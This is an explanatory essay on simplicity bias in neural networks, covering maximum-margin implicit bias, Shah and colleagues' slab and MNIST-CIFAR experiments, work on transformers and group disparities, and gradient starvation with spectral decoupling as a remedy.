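# Simplicity bias in neural networks, and whether an invertible output mapping can counteract it

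## Features, output layers and what simplicity bias means

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to rely on the simplest features that predict the right answer, and to neglect more complex features that predict it as well or better. It matters most when the data change, because a simple feature can work perfectly on the training examples and fail on new ones where the neglected feature would still have worked.

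*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) and *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) both use the standard example of an image classifier that has to tell swans from bears. Suppose every swan in the training images is white and every bear is black, so that colour and shape each predict the label. Colour is far easier to compute, because roughly adding up pixel brightness is enough, while telling a long neck from a heavy body in any pose takes much more computation. A network that uses only colour gets every training image right, but it labels a polar bear "swan" and a black swan "bear", whereas one that uses shape would label both correctly.

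### The parts of a classifier

The word "feature" has two meanings in this literature. An input feature is a property of the input that helps to predict the label, such as colour or shape. Morwani and colleagues point out that nobody has a rigorous general definition of input features, so most experimenters build datasets in which they put the features in by hand. A learned feature is one activation in the network's penultimate layer, the last layer before the output.

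Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, propose a remedy that works on the output layer. In their notation, the backbone is every layer up to and including the penultimate one, and it turns an input x into a list of m learned features, f(x). The linear head is the final layer, a table of weights W with one row per learned feature and one column per class. It produces one output score per class, called a logit. The logits are Wᵀf(x), so each is a weighted sum of the learned features, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. With two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the predicted class.

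A toy version shows that changing only the head can change the prediction. Suppose the backbone produces two learned features, one for colour and one for shape, each equal to +1 when the animal looks like a swan in that respect and −1 when it looks like a bear. One head gives colour weight 3 and shape weight 1, and another gives colour weight 1 and shape weight 3. Colour and shape always agree on the training images, so both heads score every white swan +4 and every black bear −4. For a polar bear (colour +1, shape −1), the first head gives 3 − 1 = +2, a swan, and the second gives 1 − 3 = −2, a bear. The first head is wrong even though the backbone's features include the animal's shape.

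These heads also have the same training loss. The usual loss is cross-entropy. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1 and a score s, it equals log(1 + exp(−ys)), which is large when the score has the wrong sign and close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign. For more classes, each logit is exponentiated and divided by the sum of the exponentials to give a probability, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Standard training minimises the average loss over the training data, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Gradient descent does this by repeatedly moving all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples. In the toy case, both heads have a loss of log(1 + e⁻⁴), about 0.018, on every training image.

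Colour is a spurious feature here because its link to the label can break outside the training data, while shape is a core feature because its link holds. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the distinction with photographs of water birds and land birds, where the background usually indicates the type of bird but is misleading when a water bird is photographed on land. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on fresh data drawn like the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data drawn differently. A network that classifies by colour has perfect in-distribution accuracy on white swans and black bears, but zero out-of-distribution accuracy on polar bears.

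Spurious features can be complex as well as simple. Marty and colleagues built a dataset in which a watermark helps to predict the label but is unreliable. The watermark is also complex, because using it means memorising many arbitrary patterns. Simplicity bias steers a network away from such a feature.

### The maximum-margin classifier

For linear classifiers, we know exactly which of two heads gradient descent will find when both fit the training data equally well. Much of the later argument about output layers depends on this result.

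A dataset is linearly separable if some linear classifier gets every example right, and usually many do. For example, on a graph with colour on the horizontal axis and shape on the vertical, two swans might sit at (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), and two bears at the mirror-image points (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5). A vertical line through the origin separates them using colour alone, but the nearest animals are only 0.5 away from it. A diagonal line through the origin, from upper left to lower right, also separates them, and all four animals are about 1.41 away. No other line through the origin is as far from its nearest animal. The distance to the nearest example is called the margin, so the diagonal line is the maximum-margin classifier, also known as the hard-margin support vector machine. This classifier is defined by the weight vector w with the smallest length ‖w‖ such that y(w·x) ≥ 1 for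 every training example. Here w = (½, ½), so colour and shape get equal weight.

The four points come from Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, who proved that gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss ends up pointing in exactly this direction. Nothing in the loss mentions margins, which is what makes the result surprising. Their theorem gives the weights after t steps as

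w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. The first term keeps growing and the second does not, so the direction of w(t) converges to that of ŵ.

This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. The loss never quite reaches zero, so once a classifier has every example right, scaling up its weights always lowers it further. Doubling the toy head from (3, 1) to (6, 2), for example, cuts the loss from 0.018 to about 0.0003. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction can converge. Each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to exp(−score). If two swans have scores 1 and 2, the one nearer the boundary contributes about 2.7 times as much as the other. Once the weights are ten times larger, the scores are 10 and 20, and the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Late in training,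 only the nearest examples have any influence, so the weight vector becomes a combination of those examples, which is the condition that defines the maximum-margin classifier.

Slow convergence and the choice of optimiser limit how far this carries over to real networks. The gap between the current direction and the final one shrinks extremely slowly, like 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, for 4,000 epochs (passes through the data). Between epoch 50 and the end, the size of the last layer's weights roughly doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5, and the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, with a little of that improvement coming after the training error had reached zero. Few people train for that long, so most heads stop well short of the limit. In their experiments,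 adding momentum did not change the final direction, but Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, led to a different one.

The theorem is also about a linear model with fixed inputs. It covers the head of a deep network if the backbone has stopped changing and the learned features are linearly separable. A multiclass version holds for almost all separable datasets. In 2020, Lyu and Li extended the result to homogeneous deep networks, in which scaling all the weights by a factor scales the output by a power of that factor. *Position* (2026) describes their experiments, in which margins on image data kept growing after the network had fitted the data.

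Standard bounds in learning theory imply that classifiers with large margins generalise well, and the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses them to explain why gradient descent finds solutions that work on new data. But this makes simplicity bias harder to understand, because the maximum-margin classifier in the picture above gave shape as much weight as colour. Shah and colleagues also point out that such classifiers are inherently robust to small changes in the input, which real networks are not. Part of the difficulty is that the margin for a linear head is a distance between lists of learned features. The picture gave colour and shape one axis each, but a backbone need not represent them equally.

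### From a virtue to a fault

Researchers first saw simplicity bias as helpful, because it might explain why large networks generalise even though they can memorise their training data, including data with random labels. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) suggested that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards. They trained a network for a single epoch from 100 different random starting points. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly in every run and others incorrectly in every run. On pure noise, the examples differed much less in difficulty. They conjectured that a few simple patterns account for the easy examples, and that networks reliably learn these patterns within the first epoch.

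Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, went further and located the bias in the network before any training. They took a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, which could in principle compute almost any of 2¹²⁸ functions, drew its weights at random up to ten billion times, and counted which functions came up. By their extrapolation the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, and all the frequent functions were simple ones. If real-world tasks are simple too, they argued, this accounts for good generalisation. (The same network generalised poorly when the target function was complex.)

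Extending claims about random weights to trained ones requires assuming that SGD picks fairly evenly among the weight settings that fit the training data. How much the initial weights affect the trained network seems to depend on the training recipe. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of the initial weights in a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%, even though every version fitted the training data almost perfectly. With a well-tuned recipe, the difference disappeared. They measured the effect of initial scale, not simplicity, so this doesn't refute the 2018 argument, but it does make it risky to infer a trained network's behaviour from an untrained one.

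Shah and colleagues then treated simplicity bias as a possible weakness. On datasets built for the purpose, they found that networks preferred simple features strongly enough to ignore everything else. They conjectured that the same happens on ordinary datasets, which could explain why a changed background, or a perturbation too small to notice, can ruin a network's accuracy. They also used the term in a slightly different sense. Valle Pérez and colleagues meant a bias towards functions that are simple as a whole, while Shah and colleagues were asking which of several available features a network uses, which is the sense that matters for the swans and bears example.

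### What "simple" can mean

Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces in a decision boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from that feature. If all the negative examples lie to the left along one input coordinate and all the positive ones to the right, one piece separates them. If the classes alternate in five bands, it takes four. This definition is precise, but using it requires knowing what the features are in advance. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) makes the related criticism that such measures need carefully controlled datasets.

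Another approach treats the network's output as a sum of waves and defines it as simple when low-frequency waves dominate. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues describe low-frequency functions as ones that "vary globally without local fluctuations", and find that networks learn them faster. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that for shallow, very wide networks, the time needed to learn a component grows with the square of its frequency, so ten times the frequency takes about a hundred times as long.

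Simplicity can also mean a short description. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function. No algorithm can compute it, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a substitute based on how well the function's outputs compress. Marty and colleagues also measure description length, counting the bits needed to write down the model plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes.

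Finally, some work in effect calls a pattern simple if gradient descent learns it quickly. But if "simple" just means "learned early", the claim that networks learn simple things first is true by definition. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) avoids this circularity by using an independent measure of complexity, the number of layers in a smaller network trained on the same task. However, the paper acknowledges that the correct measure is unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and even the initial weights.

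These definitions often agree, and colour is presumably the simpler feature under all of them for swans and bears, but they can differ. If the classes alternate along a coordinate in a thousand equal bands, the rule has a short description, but the boundary needs 999 cuts and the function has a very high frequency. Shah and colleagues note that gradient methods fail on periodic features with many bands, which is why they used only five and seven. Conversely, a flat boundary in fifty dimensions with arbitrary coefficients has one linear piece but a long description, because all the coefficients' digits must be written down. Low frequency doesn't guarantee fast learning. According to *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, two-layer networks without the usual constant offsets cannot learn certain low-frequency functions at all. When Valle Pérez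 and colleagues compared several complexity measures on the same functions, the measures correlated but differed in which regularities they captured.

So a claim that networks prefer simple features is only as clear as its measure of simplicity. The looser definition, a preference for simple predictive features over complex ones, is good enough when the features differ as plainly as colour and shape do. It is less reliable for natural photographs, because nobody has a list of their features.

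### Never learned, or learned and ignored?

A network might misclassify a polar bear as a swan for either of two reasons. The backbone may not have computed anything about shape, in which case no choice of head can help, because f(x) doesn't contain the information. Or the learned features may include shape, but the head gives it too little weight, as the (3, 1) head did. Addepalli and colleagues treat the extent of simplicity bias as the result of both how diverse the learned features are and how much the head uses them. Experiments are needed to determine which factor dominates in practice.

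How simplicity bias could be fixed depends on whether the network has learned the complex features. If it hasn't, the backbone has to be trained differently. If it has, but simpler features outweigh them, changing the output layer alone might make the network use them. Addepalli and colleagues think this can be done by penalising a head whose logits don't contain enough information to reconstruct the learned features.

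## Experiments that measure reliance on the simplest feature

To measure which features a network uses, Shah and colleagues made datasets in which they chose every feature and its complexity.

### Slabs and stacked images

The experiments start with one-dimensional blocks, each a single number that helps predict one of two labels. In a linear block, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so one cut at zero separates them. In a k-slab block, the two classes alternate in k bands along the line, and separating them takes k − 1 cuts. By the linear-pieces definition, a linear block therefore has a complexity of one, a 5-slab block of four and a 7-slab block of six. The gap between neighbouring bands is 0.2 by default in every block, so the slabs aren't harder just because their classes are closer together.

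Each dataset combines many blocks. The main dataset has 50 coordinates, of which one is a linear block and the other 49 are 5-slabs. Every coordinate predicts the label perfectly on its own. Another dataset has one 5-slab and forty-nine 7-slabs, so even its simplest feature is nonlinear. Shah and colleagues then rotated the data at random, so each input to the network is a mixture of all 50 features, and none contains the simplest feature alone.

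They also built a similar image dataset, MNIST-CIFAR. Each image has a handwritten MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always pairs a 0 with a car, and the other always pairs a 1 with a truck. The digit is meant to correspond to the linear block, and the vehicle to the slabs.

### The randomisation test

To test whether a trained network uses colour to tell swans from bears, we can give each test image the colour of another image picked at random, leaving its shape and label unchanged. Each colour is as common as before, but it no longer carries any information about the label. If the network's accuracy drops to 50%, its predictions depended on colour. We then restore the colours and do the same with shape. If accuracy doesn't change, the network ignores shape.

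Accuracy alone can fail to show that a network uses a feature. For example, the toy head gives colour weight 3 and shape weight 1. Shuffling shape lowers its score for a white swan from +4 to +2 in about half the cases, but the sign is still right, so accuracy stays at 100% even though the head uses shape. Shah and colleagues therefore also looked at the AUC and the logits. The AUC measures how well the scores rank positive examples above negative ones (1.0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance). The logits are the scores themselves, and they are the strictest check because shuffling a feature the network ignores shouldn't change them at all.

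The networks relied almost entirely on the simplest feature. The experiments used fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on the synthetic datasets, and four standard convolutional image classifiers (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) on MNIST-CIFAR.

| Dataset | Simple feature | Complex features | AUC with the simple feature shuffled | AUC with all complex features shuffled |
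|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and 5-slabs | one linear block | 49 5-slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| 5-slab and 7-slabs | one 5-slab | 49 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | digit | vehicle | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

Shuffling every complex feature also left the distribution of logits practically unchanged, so the networks' confidence did not indicate whether the features agreed. An image with a 0 above a truck, a combination that never occurs in training, gets the same kind of confident score as an ordinary image, so a monitoring system that looks for unusually low confidence would not flag it.

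Shah and colleagues found that a network with 2,000 hidden units relied on a single simple feature even when the data also contained 249 complex ones. Shuffling all 249 complex features left the AUC at 1.0, while shuffling the simple one reduced it to 0.5.

The networks were also able to learn the complex features. When the experimenters removed the linear block and trained on the same number of examples, the networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% with only the cars and trucks to learn from. Without this control, the result could just mean that the networks were too small or had too little training data.

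Unlike the first row, the second row of the table shows that the preference for simple features is relative. Networks ignore a 5-slab completely when a linear block is available, but they use only the 5-slab when the alternatives are 7-slabs. The networks in these experiments can therefore learn a boundary with four pieces, but they use the simplest feature available.

Shah and colleagues varied the training setup and the data to see whether the effect would disappear. They tried two other optimisers (Adam and RMSProp), four activation functions, dropout (which switches off random units during training), stronger and weaker penalties on large weights, and initial weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size. They reduced the number of input coordinates to two, and they swapped in other digits and other vehicles. None of these changes made a noticeable difference. They also proved a version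 of the result for networks with one hidden layer.

Starting from a network that already used the complex features did make some difference. At the suggestion of a NeurIPS referee, Shah and colleagues trained a network on 7-slabs alone, blended its weights with random ones in varying proportions, and then trained the blend on data that also contained a linear block. If the slab-trained weights made up less than half of the blend, the network ended up using only the linear block. With a larger share, it kept some reliance on the slabs, though much less than it had started with. Even a network that began with the slab solution intact came to use the linear block too. Shah and colleagues suggest this happened because its training loss wasn't quite zero at the start, so gradient descent could still reduce it.

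The randomisation test measures only what the outputs depend on. It can't distinguish a network that never learned about vehicles from one that learned about them but doesn't use them, and this limit matters for any remedy.

### When the simple feature is also the worse one

In all of these datasets the simple feature predicts the label perfectly, so a network that ignores the other features loses no accuracy until the data change. This could explain why the networks don't learn a second rule. To test this, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature imperfect. For one example in ten, they placed the linear coordinate at random in the gap between −0.1 and 0.1, regardless of the label. A classifier that uses only this coordinate has to guess on those examples and gets half of them right, so its accuracy can't exceed 95%. The other 49 coordinates were 7-slabs, any one of which is enough to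 reach 100%.

The experimenters trained six fully connected networks, each with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units, and searched 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each network. The best version of each network had a test accuracy between 94.0% and 94.9%. Shuffling the noisy linear coordinate reduced accuracy to just under 50%, which showed that the networks were relying on the least predictive feature in the dataset.

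Training accuracies ranged from 98.4% to 99.9%, so the networks fitted most of the examples that the linear coordinate couldn't settle. They did so by memorising them, even though any of 49 perfect rules would have classified those examples correctly and generalised to new ones. Networks of the same sizes reached about 100% test accuracy on 7-slabs when the linear coordinate was absent. Simplicity bias therefore hurts accuracy here on data from the same distribution as the training data, where people usually credit it with helping. Shah and colleagues caution that a failed search over 180 settings doesn't prove that no variant of SGD could do better.

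An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, which helps when the networks make different mistakes. The team made the linear coordinate noisier still, so that half the examples fell in the gap and a single network got about 75% right. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks also got about 75%. Every member relied on the same noisy coordinate, so they all got the same examples wrong and averaging could not correct the errors.

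The results differed on a dataset made only of 5-slabs, where the features are equally simple and networks with different starting weights relied on different slabs. Single networks again got about 75%, this time because the team gave them little training data, but ensembles of five and ten improved on that by roughly 15% and 20%. Shah and colleagues infer that when ensembles help in practice, they may do so by combining several simple, noisy features, such as colour and texture, without adding a complex one, such as shape. They didn't test this guess on real images.

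### Small perturbations

Image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the input that flip the prediction but are too small to matter to a person. Some perturbations are universal, meaning that the same change causes errors on most images, and these often work on networks other than the one they were designed to fool. Reliance on a single simple feature would explain why the same perturbation works across images and networks.

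If a classifier averages predictions from all the features in the slab data, an attacker has to move a sizeable share of those features across a boundary at once to fool it. The length of the perturbation needed grows like the square root of the number of features, which is a factor of about seven for 50 features. If the classifier uses only the linear coordinate, the attacker needs to move only that one, and can shift it in the same direction for every example of a class. Other networks trained on the same data will also rely on that coordinate, so the same perturbation works on them.

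Shah and colleagues computed universal perturbations for their networks and found that over 99% of each perturbation fell on the simple feature. On MNIST-CIFAR, the perturbation altered a few pixels around the digit and did not change the vehicle. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks trained on the slab data had almost the same perturbation.

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarially perturbed examples. In principle this should force the network to use more features, because no single feature can withstand a large enough perturbation. The team tested it on a dataset with ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs, in which the 7-slabs had wider gaps and were therefore harder to attack. A classifier that uses all twenty features could withstand perturbations up to a length of 0.62, and one that uses only the 5-slabs could withstand 0.30. Adversarial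 training worked perfectly up to a length of 0.25, with the networks combining several 5-slabs but still ignoring every 7-slab. From 0.30 onwards, where a robust classifier would have needed the 7-slabs, training failed and accuracy was 50%.

On MNIST-CIFAR, adversarial training raised accuracy on perturbed images from almost zero to 98% or 99%, but Shah and colleagues report that the networks still did not use the vehicle. However, their table for this experiment lists accuracies of around 50% under the heading "CIFAR10-Randomized", which would mean that the networks depended on the vehicle. The heading is probably a slip for "MNIST-Randomized", because the column shows the same 50% for ordinary networks, and that would contradict the paper's main result. Given this uncertainty, the slab experiment is safer to rely on.

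### The objection that the data are artificial

In the reports NeurIPS published on Shah and colleagues' paper, two of the four referees made the same complaint. One wrote that most of the settings were toy models and that it was unclear how much they revealed about real data. This referee also thought the paper used the word "explains" too freely, and lowered the score by a point when the authors' reply didn't settle the matter. The other wrote more bluntly, "We can always construct a dataset where a simplicity-biased algorithm will fail." Any learning method does badly on some data, so the paper needs to show that the data on which this one fails resemble data that people care about.

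I think this objection is right about what the slab experiments can establish.

These experiments show that networks can ignore better features, but not how often this happens outside the laboratory. The noisy linear block partly addresses the narrower objection that the simple feature was always perfectly predictive, but it is just as artificial as the rest.

The blunter referee also asked whether MNIST digits really are simpler than CIFAR photographs. Nobody had counted the linear pieces needed for either, though nearly everyone would agree that the digits are simpler. Using networks' preference for digits as evidence that they are simpler would be circular. The slab data don't have this problem, which is a reason to use both kinds of dataset even though they are artificial.

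The authors had blamed standard training procedures such as SGD, but a third referee, who liked the paper, thought the cross-entropy loss might be at fault. Earlier work by Jacobsen and others had suggested this, because networks trained with a modified loss learned more than the simplest solution. The referee proposed trying the invertible network from that work on the new datasets. Cross-entropy can't be the whole explanation, since the theorem for networks with one hidden layer uses the hinge loss.

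### Transformers

All the image classifiers in the original experiments were convolutional networks, which build up their picture of an image from small local patterns. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, instead split the input into pieces and learn which pieces should influence which others. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeats the MNIST-CIFAR test with ViT-Tiny, a small transformer for images. The model classified 99.85% of the test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 48.05%, about chance, when the digits were shuffled, and stayed at 99.85% when the vehicles were shuffled. Adding the penalty under study, which favours simpler functions, changed almost nothing. This is one small model on one dataset, with no spread reported over repeated runs, but the gap is so large that this hardly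 matters.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with plain fully connected networks on a different kind of feature, called a noisy parity. The input is a string of d bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in a certain half of the positions is odd or even. The network has to discover which half. Parities are hard to learn because knowing some of the relevant positions doesn't help without the rest. Longer strings are harder because there are more ways to choose the relevant half, 252 for 10 bits and 12,870 for 16 bits. Flipping a fraction of the labels makes a feature less predictive, so Paren could set difficulty and predictive power separately.

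The experiment closest to the slab data uses five weak features and one strong one. Each weak feature agrees with the label 60% of the time and is two, four or six bits long. The strong feature always agrees with the label and is two to 14 bits long. With 8,000 training examples, both kinds of network failed to use the strong feature properly once it reached ten bits, or 14 bits when the weak features were only two bits long. Both could learn a 16-bit feature on its own from the same number of examples and with less training. The weak features therefore seem to interfere with learning the strong one, although they also make the input longer, which may account for part of the difference.

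Training on an endless supply of fresh examples helped the fully connected networks but often made the transformers worse, and the transformers never learned the most complex versions of the strong feature. Paren connects this result to simplicity bias, citing Vasudeva and others (2025) and Peters and others (2026), who also found transformers strongly biased towards simple functions. But slow learning is also part of the cause. For a single 18-bit feature and a fixed amount of training, a transformer with 80,000 examples scored 50%, which is chance. With ten times as much training, it scored 100%. A network that hasn't used a complex feature may therefore just need more training, and the experiment with fresh examples lacks a control like the one Shah and colleagues used for the slabs, which could rule this out.

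Paren's experiments with two features showed a much milder bias than the noisy linear experiment, where networks relied on a feature that was right 95% of the time and ignored perfect ones. One of Paren's features was eight bits long and right 85% of the time, and the other varied in length and reliability. Given at least 80,000 examples, both kinds of network learned to use the more predictive feature in every combination. The bias was probably milder because the features were closer in difficulty, since the longer one had at most 12 bits. If so, simplicity bias is a matter of degree, and it becomes total only when one feature is far easier to learn than the others.

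The comparison between the two architectures is rough because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected networks of the same nominal width, and used different learning rates and regularisation. Paren found the transformers less sensitive to noisy labels and more sensitive to feature length, but some of that may be due to these differences in size and training.

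### Easy and hard groups of photographs

Parities are no more natural than slabs, so they don't address the referees' main complaint. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2023) uses ordinary photographs. It studies groups of examples instead of features, and examines whether training on an easier and a harder group together widens the performance gap between them.

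Their measure, the amplification factor, divides the accuracy gap between the two groups when one network is trained on both by the gap when a separate network is trained on each. For example, if separate networks get 95% on the easy group and 85% on the hard one, and a network trained on both gets 94% and 80%, the gaps are 10 and 14 points, and the amplification factor is 14/10, or 1.4. A factor above 1 means that joint training has made the hard group's disadvantage worse than its difficulty alone would predict. The groups are the same size, and in the main experiments they have the same mix of labels, so neither a majority group nor a link between group and label can explain the larger gap.

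Bell and Sagun built such tasks from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in many categories. In one task, the easy group was flowers versus aquatic mammals and the hard group was medium-sized mammals versus carnivores. ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, learned the easy group faster. It eventually classified every training image correctly, but its test accuracy stayed lower on the hard group, and the gap was wider than separate training had predicted. Across 30 such tasks, ResNet-18's amplification factor was 1.19 ± 0.12. For LeNet, a much older and smaller network, it was 0.84, so joint training narrowed the gap. However, the simpler networks did poorly on everything, which leaves less room for a gap.

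They found the same thing, with exceptions, in two datasets of social interest. On FairFace, a set of face photographs, they trained ResNet-18 to estimate age, after equalising the number of images and the spread of ages across the racial groups that annotators had assigned. The network did worse on faces labelled as Black than on most other groups, and in all but one comparison the gap was larger than expected from separate training. For faces labelled as white, the gaps to other groups were smaller than expected. On Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from homes around the world, joint training widened the gap between the poorest quarter of households and every other quarter. Comparisons with the richest quarter gave mixed results.

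This is evidence that networks show something like a preference for the easy part of the data on real photographs, and that balancing the data doesn't remove it. It is weaker evidence for simplicity bias in the sense of the slab experiments, because nobody shuffled a feature here, and a network with a factor of 1.19 is far from ignoring the hard group altogether. Two results also fit the explanation poorly. Bell and Sagun expected stronger weight decay to increase amplification by pushing the network towards simpler functions, but it had almost no effect. They also tried a penalty that pushes the network's sensitivity to its input towards a target value. A low target should favour simpler functions and a high one more complex functions, but the penalty brought the factor below 1 at every target they tried, including the low ones.

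## Why gradient descent learns simple features first

The networks in the slab experiments learned the complex features when the linear block was absent, so simplicity bias must arise from how training proceeds when both kinds of feature are available. Part of the explanation can be seen in the first few steps of gradient descent.

### The first gradient steps

Shah and colleagues proved a theorem about a simplified version of their slab data. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input coordinate, the linear one, equals y. The second is a 3-slab, which is 0 for every negative example and randomly +1 or −1 for each positive one. The remaining d − 2 coordinates are noise. The network has one hidden layer of k ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. The score is the sum of the units' outputs, half of them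 weighted by +1/√k and half by −1/√k. These output weights are fixed, and gradient descent trains only the hidden weights, which start small and random.

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × score), falls steadily until an example's score reaches 1 on the correct side, and is zero beyond that. While every example is short of 1, all examples count equally, so gradient descent changes a unit's weight for a coordinate in proportion to y times that coordinate, summed over the examples that activate the unit.

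At the start of training, noise determines which examples each unit is on for. There are so many noise coordinates that together they contribute about √d times as much to the unit's sum as the linear or slab coordinate does. Each unit is therefore on for a roughly random half of the data, and the push on each weight is half the coordinate's correlation with the label. The linear coordinate equals the label y, so their product is always 1 and the push is ½. For the slab coordinate, negative examples contribute 0 and positive ones contribute +1 as often as −1, so the push is 0.

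After one step, the linear weights outweigh the noise, and a unit with a positive output weight is on only for positive examples. This doesn't help the network learn the slab feature, because the slab coordinate is still +1 as often as −1 among positive examples. Only a weak feedback effect remains. If a unit's slab weight starts slightly above zero, the unit is on slightly more often for the upper band, which pushes the weight up a little further.

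Training ends before this feedback can increase the slab weights much. With step size η, each step adds about η/4 to every example's score, so the scores approach 1 and the loss approaches zero after about 4/η steps, or 40 steps if η is 0.1. The proof's upper bound on the slab weights grows by a factor of 1 + η/4 per step, or at most e (about 2.7) over the whole run. The linear weights end up near 2/√k, and the slab weights are smaller by a factor of roughly √d, which is about 100 for 10,000 input coordinates. By then the network classifies new data almost perfectly, so measuring its accuracy would not reveal how small the slab weights are.

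"Simple" in this theorem effectively means linearly correlated with the label. That explains why networks prefer a linear block to a slab, but not why they preferred 5-slabs to 7-slabs, since both have zero correlation with the label if their bands lie symmetrically around zero. The proof also works only for inputs of enormous dimension. With the paper's constants and a step size of 1, one of its conditions requires more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ coordinates. The theorem is best read as identifying a mechanism, and the evidence that networks of ordinary size behave the same way comes from the experiments.

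### Gradient starvation

The hinge loss stops training abruptly, but most classifiers use cross-entropy, which never quite reaches zero. This should in principle give a network time to learn the slab later, but Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Starvation* that hardly any gradient is left by then.

With two-class cross-entropy loss, each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + eˢ), where s is the score in favour of the correct class. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training, when s is about zero. Once colour alone gives an image of a white swan a score of 4, the factor is 0.018, less than 4% of its initial value. The image then contributes little to learning about shape, because the network already classifies it confidently by colour.

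How much a network learns about shape also depends on how strong colour is. Suppose a linear classifier receives colour as a number three times as large as the one for shape. The colour weight then gets three times the gradient, and each unit of that weight has three times the effect on the score, so colour contributes nine times as much as shape. When the score reaches 4, colour has supplied 3.6 and shape 0.4, whereas each would have supplied 2 if the two numbers had been equally large. Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second.

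The proof that a stronger feature starves a weaker one holds under fairly restrictive conditions. The network must be so wide that its weights barely move during training. This is called the lazy or neural tangent kernel regime, and it makes the output a linear function of the weights. The proof also assumes two classes and two features, and the features must be coupled, meaning that they occur in the same examples.

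"Simple" here means strong, and a feature is a direction in the linearised network, which may not match anything a person would recognise. In the toy example, where colour and shape agree on every training image, they would count as a single feature. Morwani and colleagues complain that the theorem's conditions are hard to interpret. The lazy regime also leaves out feature learning, which is most of what a backbone does.

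A small experiment supports the argument outside those conditions. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, with a margin of 0.1. Trained on the shifted points, the network used only the horizontal axis, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a switch to Adam did not restore the curved boundary.

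Their proposed fix, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large logits. For two classes the loss on each example becomes

log(1 + exp(−s)) + (λ/2)s²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, this is lowest at a score of about 1.6, where the example's weight in the cross-entropy gradient is still about 0.17. Making colour's contribution ever larger no longer pays, because the penalty pushes high scores back down. Any example that colour gets wrong keeps a large influence, and the network can only fix it by using something else. In the linearised network, Pezeshki and colleagues show that the penalty removes the coupling between features completely.

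The researchers tested spectral decoupling on Coloured MNIST, in which a network sorts digits into 0–4 and 5–9. The digits' colours agree with the label 80% or 90% of the time in the training data but only 10% of the time in the test data. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. Standard training scored 23.7% on the test data and spectral decoupling 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned colour. On coloured images without digits, it did as badly as the standard network, at 9.4%, but it was much less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present.

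On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from dark. Only 0.85% of the training images show blond men, and standard training got 40.4% accuracy on its worst group. Spectral decoupling raised this to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. These gains came with generous tuning, since the settings for Coloured MNIST were chosen using the test environment and the CelebA version had four settings to tune.

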